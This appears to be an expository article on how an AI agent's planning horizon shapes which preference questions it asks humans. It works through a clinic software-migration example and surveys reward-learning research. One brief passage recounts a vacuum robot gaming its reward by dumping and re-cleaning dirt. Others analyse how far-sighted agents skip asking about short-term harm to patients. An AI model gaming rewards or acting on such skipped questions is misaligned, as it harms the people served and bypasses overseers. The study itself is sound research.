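# How an agent's planning horizon affects which human preferences it asks about

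## Background: agents that must ask what people want

An AI agent is a program that acts on someone's behalf, for example by booking a flight, steering a robot arm, or moving records between computer systems. It usually starts with only a rough idea of what that person wants. It can ask, but each question takes up somebody's time, so it has to choose which questions to ask. A rule from decision theory, which predates such agents, is to ask whatever most improves the results you can expect. The rule doesn't specify how far into the future to count those results. That span of time is the agent's planning horizon. An agent that considers the next few days may find different questions worth asking than one that considers the next ten years, even if both serve the same person and know equally little about her.

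### Acting in steps

Most of the theory comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns how to behave from numerical rewards. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard model, the Markov decision process. At each time step, the agent observes the *state* of the world and takes an *action*. The world then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the present state and the action. A *reward function* scores how good each state is, or each action in a state. A *policy* specifies an action, or probabilities over actions, for every state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

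A total needs some rule for rewards that lie far off. The usual one is discounting. The designer picks a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and each further step into the future shrinks the weight of a reward by that factor:

total = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ near zero the agent is short-sighted, in the wording of the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), and with γ near one it gives future rewards much more weight. Discounting is also convenient mathematically, since even an endless stream of bounded rewards then adds up to a finite number. (One can drop it and maximise the average reward per step instead, which turns out to matter a good deal for harm that is over quickly.)

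Changing the discount factor γ alone can reverse an agent's decision. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a small example in which an agent reaches a fork where the right-hand branch gives rewards of 0, then 50, then −50, for a discounted value of 50γ − 50γ². The branch is worth 12.5 at γ = 0.5, but only about 0.5 at γ = 0.99, because the loss then counts almost as much as the gain. The agent turns right for intermediate values of γ and left when γ is very small or very large.

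People usually convert the discount factor γ into an *effective horizon*, 1/(1−γ). *POMRL* (2022), a study of planning with learned models, uses the same formula. An agent with γ = 0.9 looks about 10 steps ahead, one with 0.99 about 100, and one with 0.999 about 1,000. If each step is a day, these horizons range from about 10 days to nearly three years.

In all three cases, a little over a third of the total weight still lies beyond the effective horizon, because the share beyond step t is γᵗ. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the horizon more strictly, as the number of steps needed to cover all but a chosen share of the weight. If that share is 5 percent, the three agents' horizons are 29, 299 and 2,995 steps, about three times their effective horizons. The effective horizon is good enough for comparing agents, but less good for claiming that an agent ignores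 what lies beyond it.

### Why the agent is unsure

All of this assumes that somebody has written down the reward function, which is hard to do. Kaufmann and colleagues ask what the right reward function would be for a household robot, or for a car in a busy city, and nobody has a satisfactory answer. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, retell a textbook case in which a designer rewards a vacuum robot for cleaning up dirt, and the policy that earns the most reward is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again, forever. Even a designer who gets the goal right can forget to specify something else that matters. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a robot that crosses a room as intended but kicks a credit card under the fridge on the way, because no one thought to mention credit cards.

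One response is to have the agent start out unsure what people want. It holds a set of candidate reward functions, each with a probability, and narrows them down by asking people questions. It can ask a person to rate a single state or stretch of behaviour, or to say which of two courses of action is better. It can also ask what the person would do, and infer their preferences from a demonstration or correction.

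Comparisons, ratings and demonstrations differ in how much effort they take and how much information they provide. Kaufmann and colleagues report that people generally find comparisons easier than ratings and answer them more consistently, but that each comparison carries little information. Demonstrations provide more information but take more work, and people often don't demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. An agent built on a language model can ask its question in words, but human time is scarce whatever the format.

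### What an answer is worth

The *value of information* of a question is how much more reward an agent expects if it hears the answer before acting. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines this for language-model agents. For each answer the person might give, the agent works out the best action it could then take and the reward it would expect. It averages these rewards, weighted by the probability of each answer, and subtracts the reward it expects from the best action it could take without asking. The agent asks if the difference exceeds the penalty for asking.

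Suppose a traveller can take a morning or an evening flight to London, and the agent estimates a 60 percent chance that she prefers the morning. Booking the flight she prefers gives a reward of 10, and booking the other gives 2. If the agent books the morning flight without asking, the expected reward is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8. If it asks first, it books the right flight and gets 10, which is 3.2 more. The agent should therefore ask if interrupting her reduces the reward by less than 3.2, and otherwise book the morning flight without asking.

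Now suppose the agent does not know whether she also cares a great deal about legroom. Both planes have the same cramped seats, so her answer would reveal how uncomfortable she will be, but the agent would book the same flight either way. A question has no value to the agent if the answer cannot change what it does, however much the preference matters to the person.

*The Value of Knowledge*, by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, presents the general theorem that free information never lowers the expected result of a decision. Frank Ramsey sketched the theorem in the 1920s, and I. J. Good published it in 1967. Free information raises the expected result unless every possible finding would lead to the same act or the decider is already certain of the finding. The proof assumes that getting the information doesn't change the options. Skyrms's counterexample is an Abbott and Costello film in which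 Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check, which uses it up.

A fact can greatly affect how well a plan turns out and still not be worth asking about, because knowing it would not change the plan. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) built 43 planning tasks in which a human operator knows facts that the agent lacks, and used an optimisation program to compute which of those facts change the best plan. One task is to blend candy for profit. Once the other facts are known, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but leaves the best recipe the same, so the agent gains nothing by asking about it. The price of maltose is worth asking about because it changes the recipe. (Tang and colleagues score facts by worst-case loss instead of expected gain, but a fact that scores zero on their measure also has zero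 value of information.) The four leading language models they tested followed this logic only loosely, uncovering 39 to 52 percent of the facts that changed the best plan and 32 to 41 percent of those that did not.

The cost of asking also affects when an agent asks. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that is missing one requirement and can either search for it or pay a fee to ask a busy human. In the worked example, the agent asks at once if the fee is 1.5 or less, after three failed searches if the fee is 8, and after six if it is 60.

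### Active reward learning and assistance games

In *active reward learning*, the agent chooses which questions to ask a human about the reward function. Early methods tried to learn the whole function equally well, which wastes questions. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a robot that collects food for someone whose tastes it does not know. The robot has four moves, and there are four kinds of food. Only two routes could plausibly be best. Both pick up the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020), which penalizes the agent for each reward it observes, makes the same point about states that no policy can avoid, such as the opening position in chess. The agent should never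 accept a penalty to learn the rewards of those states.

*Assistance games* model the human as a second player. In the original definition, by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the human and the robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function. Nobody has to program the robot to ask or instruct the human to teach, since both benefit when the robot learns. In their example, the human makes two office supplies, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the human values a paperclip at 0.51 and a staple at 0.49. Working alone, she would make two paperclips. But a robot that initially considered every preference equally likely would infer a strong preference from this and make 90 paperclips, worth 45.9 to her, when 50 of each would have been worth 50. She does better to make one of each, which gives up 0.02 in value but shows the robot that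 she values the two almost equally.

Solving such games exactly means planning over everything the robot might come to believe, which Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, note is intractable in general. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, used an approximate method to train an assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft without telling it which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible structures the player had in mind. With its help, a simulated player needed 158 building actions instead of 200 and finished more of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues contrast this with the usual training of chatbots on human ratings, which rewards each reply separately and so discourages clarifying questions. All these definitions of the game include a discount factor shared by the human and the robot. The model therefore makes the strong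 assumption that the human weighs next week against next year exactly as the robot does.

### The clinic

Suppose an agent is asked to move a clinic's appointment system to new software. The move takes ten days, and the new system then runs for years. The ten days are the *interim phase*, the limited period between starting the job and reaching a lasting condition. That lasting condition is the *steady state*, which yields reward, high or low, for as long as the system is in use.

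Cutting the clinic's phone line during the move would make the work easier, but the agent does not know whether the line is allowed to be down in working hours. The clinic might hardly notice because most patients book online, or it might have older patients who book only by phone. A question about this is an *interim question*, and the harm to patients if the agent guesses wrong is *interim harm*. Some of that harm ends once the line is back, but some may last if a patient who could not get through gives up on seeing a doctor.

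The agent also doesn't know the answer to a *steady-state question*: which booking rule the clinic wants afterwards. The clinic might want to hold back some appointments each morning for urgent cases, or give every slot to whoever books first.

Unlike the question about the cherry, each of these questions can change the plan. If the line has to stay up, the agent does the work at night; if the clinic wants slots for urgent cases, the agent sets the software up differently. The agent therefore has to weigh the value of each answer against the disruption to a busy practice manager. It could also ask nothing, go ahead and wait for complaints. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) includes that option in its formula, because an action that the user can correct also provides information. This may be reasonable for a booking rule that the clinic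 can correct in the second week, but by the time anyone complains about the phone line, some patients will already have failed to get through.

An agent's planning horizon fairly clearly affects how much it tries to find out. Krueger and colleagues point out that, in their simplest setting, the value of an answer can only fall as the remaining time shrinks, so the best strategy is to ask early and then stop. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares an agent that is also rewarded for reducing its uncertainty with one that plans for task reward alone. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the two behaved identically, each making about six observations in a simulated diagnosis task. At γ = 0.99, the information-seeking agent's success rate was 7 percentage points higher in diagnosis and 22 points higher in a gambling task. These agents observed their surroundings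 and had no human to consult. The comparison also covers only how much they observed and how well they performed, not what they would choose to investigate.

In the clinic example, a far-sighted agent may ask about the booking rule and skip the phone line. A wrong booking rule does harm every day for years, and an agent with a longer horizon counts more of those days. A phone outage does harm for ten days at most, and an agent that looks a hundred days ahead already counts almost all of that harm. Nobody appears to have tested this directly by lengthening an agent's horizon and counting its questions of each kind, so the case has to rest on derivation and on experiments in related settings.

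## How the planning horizon sets the value of a question

A geometric series is enough to make the argument about the clinic exact. Suppose the interim phase lasts T steps and the steady state then goes on forever. Write d_I for the expected gain per step, during the interim phase, from knowing the answer to the interim question. Write d_S for the expected gain per step, once the steady state has begun, from knowing the answer to the steady-state question. The agent asks at the outset and hears the answer at once. Adding up the discounted gains gives the value of each answer:

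V_I = d_I (1 + γ + … + γᵀ⁻¹) = d_I (1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

V_S = d_S (γᵀ + γᵀ⁺¹ + …) = d_S γᵀ/(1 − γ)

Both formulas divide by 1 − γ, which goes to zero as the horizon lengthens. In V_I, the numerator shrinks just as fast, so the value levels off and never exceeds d_I·T, the undiscounted sum of the gains over T steps. In V_S, the numerator approaches d_S, so the value grows without limit, roughly in proportion to the effective horizon.

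The discount factor affects the value of a question because the answer informs a plan with many steps. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023) measures a question's value by the expected change in the value function at the agent's current state, and the value function is a discounted sum of future rewards. In *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019), the answer informs a single recommendation, so there are no later steps to discount and no horizon to set.

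In *Why wait?*, Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) work through a small case in which information is worth more to a more patient agent. The agent can take a safe option that gives a known reward at every step, or a risky one that gives 1 at every step if it is good and 0 if it is bad. One try shows which it is. If the risky option has a 10 percent chance of being good, then by their formula the agent should try it whenever the safe reward is below 0.53 (at γ = 0.9), 0.92 (at γ = 0.99) or 0.991 (at γ = 0.999). The agent gives up at most one step's reward by trying, and what it learns can increase its reward at every later step, which makes this a steady-state answer. An interim answer is useful for only T steps, so once the agent looks well past step T, further patience adds almost nothing to the answer's value.

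The same split holds for discounted totals in general. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, set out an expansion that goes back to David Blackwell in 1962. It writes the discounted value of any policy as

gain/(1 − γ) + bias + a remainder that vanishes as γ approaches 1.

The *gain* is the policy's average reward per step over an unlimited future, and the *bias* is the total it collects above or below that average. A phone outage of ten days leaves the gain alone and changes only the bias, which has no factor of 1/(1 − γ) in front of it. (An agent that maximises the gain and nothing else, which is the limit at γ = 1, gives the outage no weight at all.)

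### The clinic in numbers

In this example, the interim phase is the ten days of the move, so T = 10, and reward is in arbitrary units. Working at night reduces reward by 20 a day. Working in the daytime, with the phone line down, reduces it by 80 a day if the clinic needs the line and by nothing if it doesn't, and the agent thinks the two are equally likely. Without an answer, the agent works at night, because the expected loss in the daytime is 40 a day. With an answer, it has a half chance of working in the daytime with no loss and a half chance of working at night with a loss of 20, so the expected loss is 10 a day. The answer therefore reduces the expected loss by 10 a day, so d_I = 10.

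The right booking rule is worth 2 a day and the wrong one 0, and each rule is again equally likely to be right. A guess is worth 1 a day on average and knowing is worth 2, so d_S = 1. The two decisions don't affect each other, so the values of the two answers add up.

| γ | Effective horizon (days) | V_I, phone line | V_S, booking rule | Daily gain at which a steady-state question ties with the phone line |
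|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 65.1 | 3.5 | 18.7 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 95.6 | 90.4 | 1.06 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 99.6 | 990 | 0.10 |

Going from γ = 0.99 to γ = 0.999 raises the value of the phone-line question by 4 percent and multiplies the value of the booking question by eleven. The two are worth the same when

γᵀ = d_I/(d_I + d_S),

which here means γ¹⁰ = 10/11, or γ ≈ 0.9905, an effective horizon of about 105 days. A rough version needs no logarithms. The phone-line answer is worth at most 100 in total and the booking answer 1 a day, so the booking answer needs about 100 days of steady state to catch up.

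By the same calculation, an interim answer worth ten times as much per day delays the crossover to about 1,005 days. Higher interim stakes delay the crossover but never prevent it if the steady state lasts forever. They can prevent it if the steady state ends. If the clinic replaces the software after five years, for example, V_S can't exceed 1,825 however patient the agent is, so an interim answer worth more than about 183 a day remains the more valuable one at every horizon.

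The value of the question differs from the size of the harm it concerns. In the clinic as described, an agent that never asks works at night, the patients get through, and the only loss is night work that may have been unnecessary. Suppose instead that night work carries a loss of 50 a day. The uninformed agent then prefers the daytime gamble, with an expected loss of 40. Asking lowers the average to 25, so the answer is worth 15 a day, about the same as before. But if the agent doesn't ask, the phone line is now down during working hours for ten days, with an even chance that the clinic can't do without it. Skipping interim questions leads to interim harm when the cautious way of working carries a high loss, and to needless caution when that loss is low. The horizon doesn't affect which of these happens here, because both ways of working take the same ten days.

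### When a lower rank means no question

In the table, the value of the phone-line question rises from 65 at the shortest planning horizon to nearly 100 at the longest. Its rank among the questions the agent could ask falls, but an agent that asks every question worth asking will still ask it.

Subtracting a fixed amount of reward for each question has exactly this effect. If the deduction is 5 units for the practice manager's time, the agent with γ = 0.9 asks about the phone line (value 65.1) but not the booking rule (value 3.5). The agents with longer horizons, γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.999, also ask about the booking rule.

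Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, illustrate such a fee with a medical trial in which it costs £5,000 to have doctors evaluate one more patient. What matters, they point out, is the fee relative to the total returns the agent can expect: if it is very large the agent should rely on what it already believes and never ask, and if it is very small the agent can always ask. One stopping rule they test has the agent keep asking as long as the fee, times a tuned number that stands for the queries needed to change its mind, is less than the possible improvement per episode times the number of episodes left. Krueger and colleagues likewise make the number of queries about a state proportional to the episodes remaining. More time ahead means more questions in both cases. (In both, the extra time consists of further episodes that replay the beginning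 of the task as well as its end, so it helps interim and steady-state questions alike.)

*Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* reports similar results for information-seeking agents that had no human to ask. Information-seeking gave no advantage at γ = 0.95 either, and the benefit appeared only somewhere between 0.95 and 0.99. In a simpler task with a single kind of observation, the agents succeeded at least 99 percent of the time at every discount factor. A short horizon suppresses information-gathering whose benefit takes several steps to arrive, but none of these results suggest that a long horizon suppresses anything.

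The phone-line question drops out only if the minimum value a question needs for the agent to ask it rises with the horizon. The phone-line question is never worth more than 100, so a threshold that keeps rising eventually exceeds its value. At least three ordinary design decisions produce such a threshold.

If the manager has time for only one question, the agent asks about the phone line at γ = 0.99, by a narrow margin, and about the booking rule at γ = 0.999. Lindner and colleagues work with a softer version of this limit. They assume the agent can act in the environment more easily than it can query the expert, so it should find a good policy with as few queries as possible.

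A larger ration of questions helps less than one might expect, because a real booking system has dozens of settings. The last column of the table gives the daily gain at which a steady-state question is worth as much as the question about the phone line. With a ten-day horizon, that gain is 18.7 a day, which hardly any setting reaches. With a thousand-day horizon, it is only 0.10 a day, so ten questions about the wording of reminders and the order of a menu could use up a ration of ten and leave the phone-line question unasked.

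If the manager really has so little time, the agent is right by its own estimates, since each question it asks is worth more than the one it leaves out. But the limit on questions is often an arbitrary number in a settings file. In that case, the agent gives up an answer worth nearly 100 to save the manager about 5.

**Rescaled returns.** Discounted totals at different horizons are awkward to compare because they grow with 1/(1 − γ), so researchers often multiply them by 1 − γ. Dewanto and Gallagher show that the rescaled total approaches the average reward per step as γ goes to 1. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) uses the same rescaling for an assistant that learns the true reward function only at some later time. It proves that the assistant's rescaled return is the sum of two terms. The first is the reward it collects before it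 learns the answer, multiplied by 1 − γ. The second is its ability, once it knows the answer, to achieve whatever the human turns out to want. At γ = 1, the reward collected before the answer no longer counts.

Multiplying every quantity by the same number changes no decision, but rescaling the returns without also rescaling the fee per question can change which questions the agent asks. In rescaled units, the phone-line question is worth 6.5 at γ = 0.9, 0.96 at γ = 0.99 and 0.10 at γ = 0.999, while the booking question is worth 0.35, 0.90 and 0.99. With a fee of 0.5, the agent asks only about the phone line at γ = 0.9, about both at γ = 0.99, and only about the booking rule at γ = 0.999. It stops asking about the phone line when its effective horizon reaches about 195 days.

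In the original units, that fee of 0.5 is 5 at the ten-day horizon and 500 at the thousand-day horizon. The designer has unintentionally made the fee for the manager's time a hundred times higher. Unlike a ration, this increase has no justification even from the agent's own point of view, and it would be easy to miss because nothing in the code refers to interim questions.

**A relative stopping rule.** An agent also needs a rule for when to stop asking. Regan (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, aims to specify the reward function only as precisely as an optimal or near-optimal policy requires, and *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* suggests using the value of information to decide when to stop. Both ideas are sensible, and neither makes an agent neglect interim questions as long as "near-optimal" means within a fixed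 amount of the optimal value.

The result is different if "near" means within some percentage. Suppose an agent stops once its questions have removed 90 percent of the loss its ignorance would cause. At γ = 0.99 the total loss is 186, and the phone line accounts for just over half of it, so the agent has to ask about it. At γ = 0.999 the total is about 1,090. The booking question removes 990 of that, which leaves only 9 percent, so the agent stops without asking about the phone line. In this example, the agent stops needing the phone line question at a horizon of roughly 900 days.

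A tolerance on the average reward has the same consequence. Dewanto and Gallagher cite a result by Jin and Sidford that, for a suitable discount factor γ, being within ε of the best average reward corresponds to being within ε/(3(1 − γ)) of the best discounted total. The tolerance on the total grows with the horizon, so it exceeds any bounded loss once the horizon is long enough.

### What it costs to wait for the answer

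So far the agent has received its answers immediately, but a busy manager may take three days to reply. Krueger and colleagues also assume immediate answers, and they note that keeping a human on call to provide them has its own cost.

It might seem that a far-sighted agent could not afford this. It has years of benefits ahead of it, worth thousands of units, and every day of waiting postpones all of them. But postponing a long stream of benefits by three days loses only about three days' worth. Suppose the agent waits D steps before it starts, and the new system in its steady state is worth r per step more than the old one. The delay then costs

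r γᵀ (1 − γᴰ)/(1 − γ),

which never exceeds r·D. With r = 2 and D = 3, waiting costs 1.9 at γ = 0.9, 5.4 at γ = 0.99 and 5.9 at γ = 0.999, and it can't go above 6 at any horizon. (Waiting also postpones the disruption of the ten days themselves, which counts slightly in its favour, by an amount that shrinks to nothing as γ approaches 1.) The answer about the phone line is worth nearly 100 to the most far-sighted of these agents, so it should wait for it. What the agent might usefully do in the meantime is a separate matter.

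The loss from waiting is bounded, like V_I, because both depend on a fixed number of steps. Once the horizon is long, a more patient agent therefore doesn't lose more by waiting, and patience doesn't explain why an agent would act without asking.

There is an exception if the benefits compound. Tannira and Bettencourt's general rule for timing decisions compares a reward's growth rate with the agent's discount rate, and that comparison matters here too. If the benefits of the new system grow by 0.05 percent a day from the day it starts, and the agent discounts by 0.1 percent a day, each day's delay loses about twice as much value as it would with level benefits. As the growth rate approaches the discount rate, the loss rises without limit. A booking system is unlikely to behave like this, but an investment or a growing business might.

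### Where the discount factor comes from

The discount factor can decide which question an agent asks, so it matters whether the factor describes anything real. Dewanto and Gallagher distinguish discounting that belongs to the environment from discounting that belongs to the solution method. The first kind may reflect a genuine preference for earlier rewards, or a constant chance at each step that something outside the agent's control ends the process. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance each day that the clinic abandons the new software, then γ = 0.999 describes a real feature of the clinic, and an agent that ranks the booking rule far above the phone line is right about where most of the clinic's stakes lie. The second kind, which they call artificial, serves only to make the mathematics and the algorithms easier to work with.

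Tannira and Bettencourt write that reinforcement learning treats the discount factor largely as a setting chosen for computational convenience. Rawat (2026) writes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* that economists focus on estimating people's objectives from data, whereas engineers typically take the objective as given and ask how to compute a good policy for it. A discount factor that an engineer takes as given may not have been based on the preferences of the person the agent serves.

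People often choose a discount factor for purely technical reasons. In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lefebvre and Durand (2025) observe that people working in simulated environments tend to use the large discount factors common in the Atari literature, while those with real-world applications and little data often ignore the future entirely. Their analysis gives some support to short horizons, because an agent that plans far ahead with an inaccurate model can do worse than one that plans less far. Dewanto and Gallagher found that one learning algorithm, on a small navigation task, needed a discount factor of only about 0.83 to reach the best long-run average reward, and that higher values slowed it down.

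In inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers the reward function from demonstrations. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023) report in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a horizon shorter than the true one often gives better results faster, because it keeps the program from overfitting when data is limited. They propose learning the horizon together with the reward function. In the grid worlds of *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, the best effective horizon was 16 or 32 steps for gathering scattered rewards and 128 for a task that combined a distant, time-limited jackpot with small rewards nearby.

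Many of these considerations favour shorter horizons, which would help the phone-line question, while sparse or distant rewards favour longer ones. A designer could move the clinic's agent across the 0.9905 threshold just to speed up training, and so change what it asks the manager without having considered that effect.

Copying the discount factor from the human would be the obvious alternative, but *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives two reasons why this is hard. Nobody can observe the discount factor that a person uses when she compares two courses of action. Research in psychology and economics has also established that people don't typically discount by a constant factor per step in the first place. If the learning program assumes the wrong factor, it will still find some reward function that fits her answers, but possibly one under which her preferred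 policies are no longer the best. (The paper offers its advice on discounting as speculation, since no one had studied the question rigorously.)

In the clinic example, the manager's answers might reveal little about how far ahead she looks or how much she values each answer per day. Suppose she indicates that knowing about the phone line is worth slightly more than knowing about the booking rule, in the ratio 95.6 to 90.4. That ratio fits a manager who looks about 100 days ahead and values the phone-line answer at 10 a day, as in the table. It equally fits one who looks 1,000 days ahead and values it at about 105 a day because her patients are older and can't book online. An agent that plans 1,000 days ahead and assumes 10 a day would wrongly rank the phone line far below the booking rule for both managers.

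## How question-choosing algorithms pass the weighting on

To compute the exact value of a question, an agent has to solve its planning problem again for every answer the person might give. This is easy for a clinic with two open questions but infeasible for most real tasks, so practical algorithms rank questions by a quantity that takes less computation. Whether a longer horizon still moves the question about the booking rule ahead of the one about the phone line depends on what that quantity measures.

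Many algorithms build the weighting from visitation frequencies. A state's visitation frequency is the expected number of visits to it under a given policy, with later visits discounted. The policy's expected return is the sum of each state's frequency times its reward. In the clinic, the ten days of the move have a combined frequency of (1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), and the steady state has a frequency of γᵀ/(1 − γ). These are the same factors that multiplied d_I and d_S in the exact calculation, so the horizon usually has the same effect on an algorithm that weights its questions by visitation frequency.

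### Questions that separate the best plans

Information Directed Reward Learning, a method from Lindner and colleagues, uses visitation frequencies in this way. The agent draws several reward functions from its current beliefs and finds the best policy for each, so every policy in the resulting set is plausibly optimal. It picks the two policies whose difference in return it is most uncertain about, then asks the question whose answer should most reduce that uncertainty. With this method, the food-collecting robot needs two questions instead of four.

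The clinic's agent has four plausible policies, since it can work by day or by night and set up either booking rule. It is most uncertain about the difference in value between two policies that differ in both choices. On each day of the move, daytime work is either 20 better or 60 worse than night work, a standard deviation of 40. On each day of the steady state, one booking rule is either 2 better or 2 worse than the other, a standard deviation of 2. Over the whole future, the choice between day and night work therefore contributes 40(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) to the uncertainty, and the booking rule contributes 2γᵀ/(1 − γ).

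Both of Lindner and colleagues' implementations treat the agent's beliefs as Gaussian (bell-shaped), so the best question is the one that leaves the least variance. Variance is the square of the standard deviation. At γ = 0.9 the phone line accounts for about 1,400 times as much variance as the booking rule, and at γ = 0.99 for about 4.5 times as much. At γ = 0.999 the booking rule accounts for about 25 times as much as the phone line. The order switches at an effective horizon of about 205 days, compared with 105 for the exact value of information. The phone line stays ahead longer because the method is based on how uncertain the difference is and leaves out the agent's option to fall back on night work, which limits the value of the answer.

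Squaring doesn't affect which question comes first, but it can affect when the agent stops asking. Lindner and colleagues suggest stopping after a fixed number of questions or when some convergence criterion is met. A criterion of removing 95 percent of the variance would act like the relative stopping rule described earlier, because the booking answer alone satisfies it at γ = 0.999.

In the clinic example, the horizon affects the choice of question only because the Gaussian assumption has the agent summarise its beliefs by their variance. The agent faces two yes-or-no uncertainties, and without that assumption, each answer would supply exactly one bit of information about the difference in returns, whatever the horizon. This is because bits measure how many possibilities an answer rules out, regardless of how far apart they are.

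The method does need fewer questions. In one set of simulated tasks, a robot has to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. After 20 questions, the learned policies fell short of the best by 2.4 for one type of robot and 2.2 for another, compared with 12 to 18 for the alternatives. The computation took about 40 hours instead of two or three. On eight standard locomotion tasks, the method was ahead on average, but on a few it did worse than choosing questions at random.

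In the corridor, the agent first asked about movements near the starting position, and asked about other regions only as its policy learned to move. An agent that hasn't yet worked out how to finish a job will ask about the early part because none of its plausible policies get any further. The clinic's agent already knows how to complete the move, so it doesn't go through this phase.

### Time spent in a state, or what the state leads to

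A theoretical result supports weighting by visits. In *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, Zhang, Chaudhari and Castro da Silva (2026) consider an agent that has recordings of behaviour without rewards and can ask for only a few reward labels. They prove a bound on how far its final policy falls short of the best one. Labels can reduce only one part of this bound, which is the average uncertainty about rewards in the states the best policy visits, weighted by discounted visits. For the clinic, this weighting gives the ten days of the move 65 percent of the weight at γ = 0.9, 9.6 percent at γ = 0.99 and 1 percent at γ = 0.999.

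An agent can't use this ideal directly because it doesn't know the best policy before learning it. Zhang and colleagues' practical rule, SURE, multiplies the uncertainty about a state by a measure of how readily the current policy gets from that state to the most valued states. This substitution reverses the effect of the horizon. Suppose the clinic's steady state is the most valued state, and each state has its own feature. The first day of the move then has a reachability score γ¹⁰ times that of the steady state. This factor is 0.35 at γ = 0.9 and 0.99 at γ = 0.999. A more patient agent rates the interim days almost as highly as the years that follow, because the interim days lead to the steady state.

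SURE also performs well. It reached 95 percent of the performance possible with every state labeled, while using labels for 0.15 to 3.2 percent of the states, depending on the task. In the largest maze, choosing by uncertainty alone took almost 19 times as many labels.

*Which Rewards Matter?* (Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study from the same group, tested a simple visit count, labelling the states that occur most often in the recordings. In a two-room maze, this tends to miss the doorway, because the recorded behaviour rarely passes through it. With half the states labelled, the method earned an average return of 0.2 out of a possible 1, compared with 0.7 for labelling states at random. Visit counts would probably miss a ten-day move between two long-lasting systems for much the same reason, since the move is short compared with the time spent in either system.

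Chaudhari and colleagues also looked for the best possible sets of labels by testing the policies that different sets produced. The best sets included traps and other penalty states even when the budget was small. Their learner assigns a fixed value, such as zero, to any unlabelled reward, so a trap can look harmless until someone labels it. An agent has the same problem if it assumes a side effect is fine because nobody mentioned it.

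### Harm that every plan causes

Krueger and colleagues give a formula for how many times an agent should pay to observe the reward of an action in a state:

number of queries = k · E · VOI / c

Here E is the number of episodes left, c is the fee per query, k is a setting for how eager the agent is to ask, and VOI is the value of information. Only the VOI term, which contains the discount factor, can favour one state over another.

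Krueger and colleagues mostly use the greedy value of information, which assumes that the agent will learn nothing further. They warn that in simpler problems with noisy rewards, this assumption makes an agent stop asking too soon, because one more observation rarely changes which option looks best. If the clinic's manager gives vague replies and the agent would need three of them to change its plan, each reply looks worthless on its own.

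One of the test environments, the "long-Y", is a path that forks at the far end. The agent has to walk along the stem under every policy, so it should query only the two tips. Algorithms that estimated the value of information for each state did better here than algorithms that queried every state equally often. In a simple chain of states, the value-of-information algorithms earned higher rewards but asked so many questions that they did worse overall after query fees were subtracted.

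The stem of the Y is an interim phase, and the agent has no reason to ask about harms that occur during it. Suppose the clinic's old software also runs the phones, so the line has to be down for the ten days whatever the agent does. The outage might carry a loss of 80 a day or none, but finding out is worth nothing to the agent at any horizon, so it won't ask even if asking is free.

The answer can matter again if the agent can leave the old system in place. Suppose the new system is worth 2 a day more than the old one. At γ = 0.9 the answer is worth 3.5, because the agent would keep the old system without it, and learning that the outage is harmless would let it switch and gain a small benefit. At γ = 0.99, where the benefit is larger, the answer is worth 90. At γ = 0.999 it is worth nothing, because the agent will switch whatever the manager says: the new system's benefits add up to 1,980,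 and the outage can do at most 796 of harm.

The value of this question peaks at about 196, when the effective horizon is about 205 days, and falls to zero when the horizon reaches about 405 days. In this case, a longer horizon does suppress an interim question by itself, with no limit on questions and no rising threshold. In the original clinic example, the agent chose between day and night work separately from the booking rule. Here, it has to weigh the interim harm against the steady state in a single decision, and a patient enough agent always favors the steady state.

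Many of the formats in which agents ask people for preferences also leave out the option not to start. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) assumes throughout that a person can find a "choosable" option in every set she is shown. One question format in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) lets people pick only one of two courses of action or "About Equal". Participants in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* could state a preference or answer "same" or "can't tell". None of these answers means that both options are unacceptable.

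In the usual model for interpreting people's answers, the chance that someone picks one course of action over another depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so any harm common to both cancels out. If the manager compares two versions of the move, and the phone line is down for ten days in each, the learning program can't learn from her answers that she would rather keep the old system, however many comparisons she makes. The agent could use the same format to find this out, by asking her to compare a course of action in which it does the job with one in which it does nothing.

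### Learning what people want, or only what to do

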